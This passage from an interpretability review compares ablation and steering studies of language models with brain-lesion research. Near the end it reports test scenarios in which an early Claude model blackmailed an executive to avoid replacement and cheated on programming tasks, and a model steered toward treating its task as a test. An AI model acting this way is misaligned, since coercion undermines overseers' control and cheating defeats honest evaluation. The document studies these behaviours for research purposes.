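In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split compensation into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit, changes in all the other components, and normalisation. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, compensation totalled 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest.

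They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, removing enough retrieval heads from each to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the test with the backup heads held at their intact outputs, and again with both the backup and the suppression heads held at theirs. The table gives the resulting loss in logits, where a negative number means the model's preference for the correct name grew.

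| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all heads free to respond | Loss with backups held | Loss with both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

An experimenter who ablated these heads in the three smaller models would conclude that they were useless or slightly harmful. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss caused by ablation reached the output. One reason is that suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest has more suppression to release. These results show that a null result in a small model is a poor guide to a larger one. They come from one templated task, so they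 don't show that large models generally show less self-repair.

### Recovery from damaged text

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They did similar experiments on small attention-only models that they had trained on number sequences. One with ten layers still answered correctly about half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted, even though it had been trained only on undamaged sequences.

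Garg and Beck treat this as related to self-repair but distinct, since every component remains in place. When they ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the small model, accuracy on corrupted sequences changed little. They infer that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer. This null result has the weakness described above, because heads in different layers may substitute for one another. The result is also averaged over layers, which could hide one layer that matters.

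### Comparison with recovery after brain damage

People who lose their speech after a stroke often regain some of it over weeks or months, as swelling goes down, surviving tissue reorganises and they practise. Self-repair in a language model happens within a single run, in the layers after the ablated one, and involves no relearning. Even the immediate deficit that researchers measure therefore already reflects any compensation.

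### Remedies and their costs

**Joint ablation** can expose components that substitute for one another, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined.

Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and look for heads whose effect is larger when the set is removed. With three name movers and 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It no longer found the backups when the team removed other sets of three heads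 that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not only on the amount of damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar dependence on content in a vision model.

The method needs a known starting set, and it has had modest success elsewhere. Across twelve tests on several kinds of heads, its scores had an average correlation of 0.12 with the repair each head actually carried out.

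Joint effects can also be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit did. In *Accordion* (2026), which removed repeated passes through layers, the separate effects for one set of three layers added up to about three times their joint effect. Such mismatches show that the effects interact, but they don't identify the mechanism.

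**Measuring direct effects** takes much less compute, because one run of the intact model gives an estimate for every component. The estimate misses any component that works through later ones, such as a head that supplies information to an MLP. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The method also misses backup components that are inactive in the intact run, and it overstates the contribution of a component whose output later layers partly erase.

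**Freezing later components** means saving their outputs from an intact run and reusing them during the ablation. Freezing all of them gives the removed component's direct effect, while freezing a few shows whether those few were compensating. The method needs an additional run and combines activations that might never occur together. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the retrieval heads while freezing their backups caused a loss of 1.32 logits, more than the 0.89 that the removed heads had contributed, because components that were still free to change added to the loss.

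Researchers can also freeze only the normalisation scale, which removes that source of apparent repair but still lets the heads and MLPs respond. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method's success at ranking backup heads above other heads rose from 94% to 98%.

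## Dissociations and the claim that a function has a location

A lesion produces a single dissociation when it impairs one task, A, and spares another, B. A double dissociation also requires a second lesion that impairs B and spares A. Broca's patient Leborgne, who had lost his speech but understood almost everything, showed a single dissociation. Wernicke's patient Susanne Rother, who spoke fluently but had trouble understanding, seemed to make it a double dissociation.

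Researchers who find a double dissociation often conclude that each task has its own place in the system. This conclusion implies both that the tasks depend on different parts and that each part performs the task it is needed for. Lesions are much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Why a single dissociation is weak evidence

Suppose that tasks A and B use the same resource, such as the capacity to carry information about earlier words. Task A needs 80% of this resource and task B needs 40%. A lesion that leaves 60% of it intact will impair A and spare B, but this shows only that A needs more of the resource than B does.

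The damage to OLMo-7B described earlier ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text but lowered its score on a multiple-choice science test much less. This may be because the test demands less of the model than predicting text does, even though the result looks like a dissociation between writing and scientific knowledge.

A lesion may impair task A and spare task B only because A is harder and needs more of a resource that both tasks share. In that case, no amount of damage to the resource could impair B and spare A, because if too little is left for B, too little is left for A. If researchers find another lesion that impairs B and spares A, they can rule out this explanation. This is why neuropsychologists place a high value on such pairs of results, called double dissociations.

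### Double dissociation without modules

In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice found a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words in a network that had no separate modules for the two. The network turned a word's letters into a pattern of features representing its meaning. Half of its words were concrete and half were abstract, and the concrete words had many more features. Roll and colleagues cite this work as showing that graded damage is enough to produce such crossed deficits.

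The network read words through two sets of connections. The direct pathway produced a rough version of the meaning from the letters, and the clean-up pathway moved it closer to the meaning of a known word. Damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more, because the clean-up pathway could often recover the richer meanings of concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired the reading of concrete words more, because the network relied on that pathway more heavily to read them. These opposite impairments occurred even though the network used both pathways to read both kinds of word.

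Plaut analysed this result further in "Double Dissociation Without Modularity" (1995) and argued that the network's specialisation did not correspond in any obvious way to its structure. The effects of individual lesions also varied widely, which he took as a warning against drawing conclusions from single patients.

One reply is that an investigator would have been right to infer from the double dissociation that the two pathways had different jobs, but wrong to call one the pathway for abstract words and the other the pathway for concrete words. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater gave a different reply in 1995, arguing that double dissociations in networks without modules can be an artefact of small size, because a few units in a small network may happen to matter much more for one task than for the other. They expected these accidents to average out in a large network that spreads both tasks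 over many units.

Bullinaria and Chater's argument is somewhat reassuring about language models, which have millions of units, but it applies to random damage. Researchers usually choose which units to ablate by their effect on a task, so accidental effects of the damage may not average out.

### The dispute over a language network

Neuroscientists often use a localizer to find the part of a person's brain that responds to a particular kind of material. They record activity under two conditions that differ in how much they engage the ability being studied, and select the places where activity differs most. For language, volunteers read sentences in one condition and lists of made-up words in the other.

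In *The LLM Language Network* (2025, first circulated in 2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They treated each entry in each layer's residual stream as a unit, ranked the units with the same kind of *t*-test that Kryvosheieva and colleagues later used for grammar, and kept those that responded most strongly to sentences. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they chose from 131,072 units.

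The team then set the top-ranked units to zero in ten models. Removing just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had very little effect. With the top-ranked 1% of its units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but with a random 1% removed, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. The selected units also responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code, as the language areas of the brain do.

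Hanna and colleagues object that this result could occur without a language network. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick them. Zeroing these units can impair the model generally, as zeroing massive activations can, and even storing their values less precisely seriously harms the model.

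The objection is plausible, but the experiments reported so far don't settle it. A *t*-test accounts for the spread of the values, so a unit with large values scores highly only if it responds differently to the two conditions. The arbitrary-label check by Kryvosheieva and colleagues is also evidence that such tests don't simply pick the largest units. However, a large unit's response could still differ slightly but reliably between sentences and non-words, and replacing it with its own average would then be a fairer test than setting it to zero.

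Hanna and colleagues used circuits instead of a localizer. They compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that test its use, such as naming a country's capital. For each task in each of five models, they found a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with values from a misleading prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. If the models had a single language network, the overlap among the form tasks should have been much higher.

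They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. If *m* is the score of the intact model, *m*₀ its score when the whole run uses the misleading values, and *m*₁ its score when only the circuit keeps its normal values, then

faithfulness = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ (*m* − *m*₀).

A circuit that restores half of the lost performance has a faithfulness of 0.5. By this measure, circuits for form tasks did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and circuits for use tasks did better on other use tasks than on form tasks. Form and use therefore appear partly separate in these models when researchers compare what the circuits' connections can do, but not when they compare lists of those connections.

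### Do the highest-ranked units matter most?

A localizer ranks units by how they respond, and an ablation measures what happens without them. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two agree in eleven language models and five models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters.

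One of their localizers was for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. The other contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. For each localizer, the team zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing the bottom 1% or a random 1%.

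Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the others on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm. Removing the arithmetic units also lowered accuracy on the theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did, which is the opposite of what a clean double dissociation requires.

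These results show that ranking units with a localizer cannot replace ablating them. They do not refute the language localizer, which Jamaa and colleagues did not test. That localizer used 480 texts, whereas the theory-of-mind localizer used only 20 stories. The model may also use the same units for hard and easy sums to different degrees, in which case contrasting the two would miss the units required for both.

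### The best evidence for a double dissociation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

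For every MLP neuron, they calculated

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. If a neuron has the value 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and each increase of 1 adds 0.2 to the logit difference, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. This approximates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation without running a separate experiment for each neuron.

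The team took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on all the other tasks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy.

| Neurons ablated | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
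| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation for every domain, since performance on each domain's tasks also fell far more when the model lost that domain's neurons than when it lost another domain's. A single shared resource can't explain this pattern. The damage done by setting activations to zero can't explain it either, because the team obtained similar results with mean ablation. The team also tested the neurons on tasks it hadn't used to choose them, which is stronger evidence than testing them only on the task used to choose them.

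An alternative explanation is that the neurons respond to subject matter, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. They conclude that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the reasoning. Separate controls for prompt similarity also supported this conclusion. The GPT-2 comparison is only moderately strong evidence, because GPT-2 is a much weaker model in general and may also represent subject matter in less detail.

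The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although some language neurons also occurred in early layers. A function's "location" here is therefore a scattered list of neurons, not a distinct region like a fold of the cortex. The lists for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

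The size of the components probably matters too. Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs were barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of individual neurons were much more specific. Hanna and colleagues compared connections between heads and MLPs in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Han and colleagues compared neurons in far larger models. The difference in component size or in model size could explain why Hanna's team found little evidence of a common language circuit and Han's team found strong evidence.

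A dissociation also requires some other ability to remain intact after the lesion. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed 1% of a set of weights that were important in English, Chinese and French alike. They then measured how well the damaged models' activations predicted the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince*. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by 60.32%. But in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the same lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the model could no longer predict text. Any lesion that destroys a model's ability to process language would be expected to lower the correlation. The team's other lesions are more informative, because removing weights that mattered mainly for one language left the models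 working and weakened the prediction most for native speakers of that language.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia allows a more detailed test than measuring accuracy, because clinicians distinguish its types by the mistakes people make. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with little grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If damage to one part of a model produced Broca-like text and damage to another produced Wernicke-like text, that would be a double dissociation with a clear human counterpart.

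Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, report something close to this. They used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, in which 64 smaller networks called experts replace each MLP and a router selects eight of them for each token. To find the parts linked to each type of aphasia, they trained one copy of each model on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of people with Wernicke's. They ranked experts or groups of neurons by how large their weights were and how strongly training acted to change them. They then disabled the top-ranked parts in steps and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test.

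Disabling these parts produced more systematic and more aphasia-like decline than disabling random parts of the same size. However, the link between the lesion and the type of aphasia is indirect, because the ranking identifies parts that training changes when a model learns to imitate patients. A part that is useful for imitating ungrammatical speech isn't necessarily one whose loss causes such speech. The test's main result is also a single score from 0 to 100 for the severity of aphasia, and different types of aphasia can have the same score.

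Roll and colleagues tried to test such claims more strictly, using the comparison between damaged models and patients described earlier. A transformer layer has four weight matrices for attention and three for the MLP. The researchers zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix at a time. An automatic scorer checked each of the 112,426 outputs for symptoms such as missing grammatical words or repeated phrases.

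Some lesions did produce mixtures of symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than to another, which confirms part of the earlier claim. But some type will always be the closest match, even if the match is poor. A label such as "Broca-like" also hides how much the models differed from the patients in the proportions of their symptoms and in which symptoms occurred together.

Lesions in early layers consistently caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in the later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and the form of words. However, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion parameters, possibly because other layers made up for the loss. Roll and colleagues sensibly describe their lesions as a stress test of the model, not as a measurement of what each part normally does.

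### Matching individual patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared a model with 278 individual patients. The patients had named 175 pictures, and clinicians had sorted their answers into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a formal error because it is similar only in sound, and "flitterfly" is a neologism.

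The team gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text. They added random noise to its weights in 4,000 settings, varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise. They looked for a setting that matched each patient, allowing for as much variation as people show when they take the test twice. For 79.5% of the patients, at least one setting matched in all seven categories.

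Most of these experiments damaged randomly chosen units. When the team damaged only units that a localizer had identified as relevant to naming, the rate of good matches was 1.08 percentage points lower, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. If reproducing a patient's errors required damage to particular language units, using the localizer should have raised the rate. A damaged model can therefore closely match a patient even when nobody has identified which units perform which function.

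Matching proportions is also a limited test, because a model can make the right number of semantic errors on the wrong pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a model's errors with those of 88 patients, picture by picture, in eight categories. Their model has no system for assembling the sounds of words, so they predicted that its formal errors and neologisms would fall on different pictures from the patients'. The correlations for these two categories were 0.110 and 0.084, neither statistically significant. For the other six categories, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.50.

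This design has an advantage over searching for a match, because the results could have contradicted the prediction. The prediction was not entirely independent, though, because several members of the team had already noticed in the study of 278 patients that formal errors were unusually rare in the model. With a correlation of 0.5, the model and the patients share only about a quarter of the variation between pictures.

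### Searching for a lesion that produces a symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is the most direct attempt to produce a chosen type of aphasia. Its team trained a classifier on transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier sorts a text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a class that combines two milder types, or "model scrambles", meaning broken output that no patient would produce, such as endless loops and stray brackets.

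To find a lesion that produces Broca's aphasia, the team's search method first ablates each attention head separately and ranks the heads by how Broca-like the model's answer becomes. It then ablates the heads cumulatively, in order of rank, until the classifier gives the answer a probability above 0.5 of being Broca's aphasia. Finally, it restores every head it can without losing this result.

The team tried this in 42 settings, combining seven models, two stories and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. The search succeeded in 38 of them. Methods that chose parts by comparing the model with patient transcripts, without using the classifier to guide the search, succeeded in 2 to 10. In one case, removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B turned its fluent account of Cinderella into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The damaged model still answered that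 it knew the story.

The same classifier was used to guide the search and measure its success, so the search might have found text that the classifier mislabeled. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers, so mislabeling is unlikely to explain the results in general.

A more serious problem is that a search can succeed by luck. Suppose one random lesion in 200 makes a model's answer look like Broca's aphasia. A search through 1,280 lesions, the most that one of the rival methods could try for each setting, would then find about six such lesions, even if no part of the model had a special role in grammar. Finding one would show only that the model can produce Broca-like text when damaged in that way.

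The team's follow-up tests are more informative about normal organisation than the 38 successes. When they gave the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions the other story and several new prompts, the targeted type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. If the removed heads were responsible for grammar, removing them should have produced ungrammatical speech about sandwiches as well as about Cinderella. The lesions did harm the models' language in general. Across all the successful lesions, the typical damaged model got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact.

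The Broca and Wernicke lesions for a given model and story also overlapped heavily, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also in the larger one. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. These results are a poor basis for claiming a double dissociation, which requires two lesions with different effects on the same tests.

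For most heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone removed the targeted symptom. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles, and only 13% were normal. The symptom depended on an exact combination of missing heads, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them contributes to fluent speech.

Searching can still show what kinds of failure a model is capable of and suggest a set of heads for further study. But the set supports a claim about normal function only if it passes tests that weren't used to find it. The same symptom should appear on new prompts, and searches that start from different prompts should find mostly the same heads.

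### The microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that lesions can badly mislead even an experimenter with complete access to a system that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

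Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. An experimenter who followed the usual reasoning might call some of these Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors. The experimenter would even have a perfect double dissociation as evidence, since each kind of lesion stops one game and leaves the other running.

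The conclusion would still be wrong, because the chip has no part for any game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and every program uses the same circuits. A transistor might matter to only one game because, for example, only that game adds numbers large enough to need it while starting up. Jonas and Kording point out that such a result is unlikely to generalise to other games.

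The example is an imperfect guide to language models. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training shapes a language model's weights to suit the tasks in its data, so the model could develop parts for particular tasks. The chip also has little ability to compensate for a lost transistor. And checking only whether a game starts can't distinguish a small fault from a large one.

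But the example does show that a dissociation alone can't establish what a part does. The lesions correctly show that Donkey Kong depends on certain transistors and Space Invaders doesn't. They don't show what those transistors do, and "running Donkey Kong" is the wrong description. Likewise, "reading abstract words" doesn't describe what either of Plaut and Shallice's pathways does.

The evidence for a localized function is stronger for the neurons that Han and colleagues found than for the Donkey Kong transistors, because ablating the neurons also impaired other tasks in the same domain. The heads in the Cinderella experiment failed that kind of test. Even so, "physical reasoning" may be only an experimenter's name for a group of tasks that happen to use the same smaller operations. To find out, researchers would have to work out what the neurons compute, as engineers can for an adder,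 and then predict which new tasks will fail without them.

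## Steering and the claim that an activation pattern is sufficient

Steering is the language-model counterpart of Penfield's electrical stimulation of the brain. Researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether a behaviour appears or becomes more common. If it does, they often call the activation pattern sufficient for the behaviour.

### Building and adding a steering vector

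The most common recipe starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?* gives a small example with 40 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a frightening situation with a safe one without using emotional words. In one pair, somebody stands at the edge of a rooftop or at the edge of a meadow. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
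2. Average the activations over the frightening prompts, and separately over the safe ones.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

If the stream had only two entries and the averages were (4, 7) and (1, 7), the vector would be (3, 0). The second entry is zero because the two averages have the same value there. The vector also includes any other systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the frightening prompts mention more buildings, the "fear" vector will also carry some information about buildings.

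Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a larger version of this recipe to build vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The team averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team reduced this by removing the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

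Researchers can also take a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the amount of that direction in the activation. Training pushes almost every *f* to zero on any given text, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Researchers call each direction a feature and choose its name by reading the texts on which its *f* is largest. In 2024, Anthropic increased the *f* of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

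Whichever way researchers obtain the vector *v*, they steer by replacing the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

*h′* = *h* + *λv*,

where *λ* is the strength. A negative *λ* suppresses the pattern. Researchers may steer at one layer or several, and at every token position or only at some of them.

A value of *λ* is hard to interpret on its own, because activation vectors are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state strength relative to the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer. A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

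### Dose and response

Suppose a model answers a question with yes or no. The log-odds of "yes", *L*, are the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the probability of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*L*). If each unit of steering strength adds 1.5 to *L*, steering at strength 2 adds 3. How much this changes the probability depends on the starting value of *L*.

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
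|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| −2 | +1 | 12% | 73% |
| +3 | +6 | 95% | 99.8% |

The push is the same in every row, but counting answers would show a large effect in the second row and almost none in the other two. Testing several strengths helps to distinguish a vector that does nothing from one that fails to change the answer because the model starts too far from the tipping point.

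A real model's behavior may not change in proportion to the steering strength, and strong enough steering makes almost any model produce nonsense, so experimenters need to check that the steered model still works. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which steered a model that writes code, omits results for a vector if more than 10% of the steered model's programs were invalid.

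### Three claims that a steering result may support

A steering vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour only under certain conditions, just as a match is sufficient to start a fire only where there is fuel and oxygen. These conditions include the model's weights, the prompt, the layer where the vector is added and the vector's strength. For example, no vector will make a model blackmail someone effectively if the prompt contains no secret to exploit.

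Researchers who report that steering worked may be making any of three claims:

1. Pushing the activations in this direction can produce the behaviour.
2. The model normally produces the behaviour this way.
3. The vector means what its label says.

Suppose researchers build a "guilt" vector from stories about guilty characters, who often say "I can't". Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, so it is sufficient to cause refusal. But when the model refuses a dangerous request in an ordinary run, an attention head that responds to weapons and poisons triggers the refusal, and there is no activity along the "guilt" vector, so the vector doesn't cause that refusal. Guilt doesn't explain the vector's effect either, because the vector works by raising the logit of "I can't" and would do so equally well if nobody in the stories had felt guilty.

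Steering tests only the first claim. To test the second, researchers have to measure activity along the vector in unsteered runs and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer when they remove that activity. To test the third, they have to check whether the vector responds to the right texts and has the expected effects on tasks other than the one they used to find it.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

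Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors affect which tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and the team used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity.

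Without steering, activation along the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with that activity's score. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then added one emotion vector at a time, at strength 0.5, to the model's activations on the words describing half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered as a control. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half the time against a rival would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

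The team repeated the experiment with 35 emotions. The effect of steering with each vector closely followed that vector's correlation with the model's preferences, measured beforehand without steering (*r* = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than the two changes in score, because there is no reason to expect the effects of arbitrary disturbances of the same size to follow the earlier correlations. It also gives some support to the second claim, since the vectors that track the model's ordinary preferences are the ones that shift them.

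It is less clear what the steering changed. The team added the vector to the description of an activity, so the model may have processed the description as if the activity were more pleasant. Similarly, a person might choose "a delightful afternoon of filing" over "an afternoon of filing" without being in a better mood.

### Emotion vectors and misconduct

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes experiments on more serious behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the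 "calm" vector lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail.

The "anger" vector shows why researchers need to test several steering strengths. At moderate strength it increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. An experimenter who tested only the highest strength and counted only blackmail might have concluded that anger made the model safer.

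The effect of steering on the blackmail rate also depends on the starting rate. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone. Suppose its rate were 1%, and a vector added 1 to the log-odds of blackmail in both the early and released versions. The rate would rise from 22% to 43% in the early version, but only from 1% to 2.7% in the released one.

Activity along the "desperate" vector also rose in runs without steering. It spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails. This timing makes the second claim plausible. A more direct test would be to cancel the spike and see whether blackmail becomes rarer. The result for "calm" is weaker evidence, because calm could counteract whatever drives the blackmail even if the "desperate" vector had no part in it.

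Anthropic found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. Suppressing "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did, and it filled the model's text with capitalised outbursts. With "desperate" added, however, the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a person who read only the text would have seen no sign that anything was different.

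### Whether the label fits

There is good evidence that the emotion vectors respond to meaning rather than to particular words. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number changes between prompts. Activity along the "afraid" vector rises as the dose approaches a lethal level.

The "desperate" vector was also active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so it should not be read as a measure of the model's own mood. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whoever has it. They found no lasting activity that corresponds to an emotional state of the assistant. They call the effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

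*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term is only partly justified. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors in Claude change the output without doing this. Human emotions also have variable patterns of brain activity, unlike the consistent, separate patterns found in the model. These objections concern how much of the ordinary meaning of "desperate" applies to the vector, and they do not affect the first claim.

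Vectors with very different labels can also have the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims) and to sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Both kinds of feature made the model treat its task as a test more often, by similar amounts. An experimenter who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming makes models look out for tests. The sycophancy result suggests that the model may instead have been eager to please and so paid more attention to what the researcher wanted.

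Testing a vector on new tasks is a stricter check on its label. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* built a vector for the contrast between deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. In Mistral-7B, the vector shifted answers to moral dilemmas in the predicted direction, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and answer. But it had no such effect on either of two measures of political views. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a vector built in the same way didn't shift even the moral answers. A smooth dose-response curve on one test is therefore good evidence that a vector affects answers on that test, but little evidence that its label holds elsewhere.

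Steering vectors may also carry several features at once or have side effects, which can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

### How reliably steering works

The averages in these studies can hide large differences between prompts. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds on 70% of prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 30%, the average effect is +1.8.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) shows that steering vectors often have the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. For each combination of dataset and prompt style, the study built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. Vectors from every prompt style raised the average preference for the intended answer, but 29% to 43% of the test examples, depending on the style, moved in the opposite direction.

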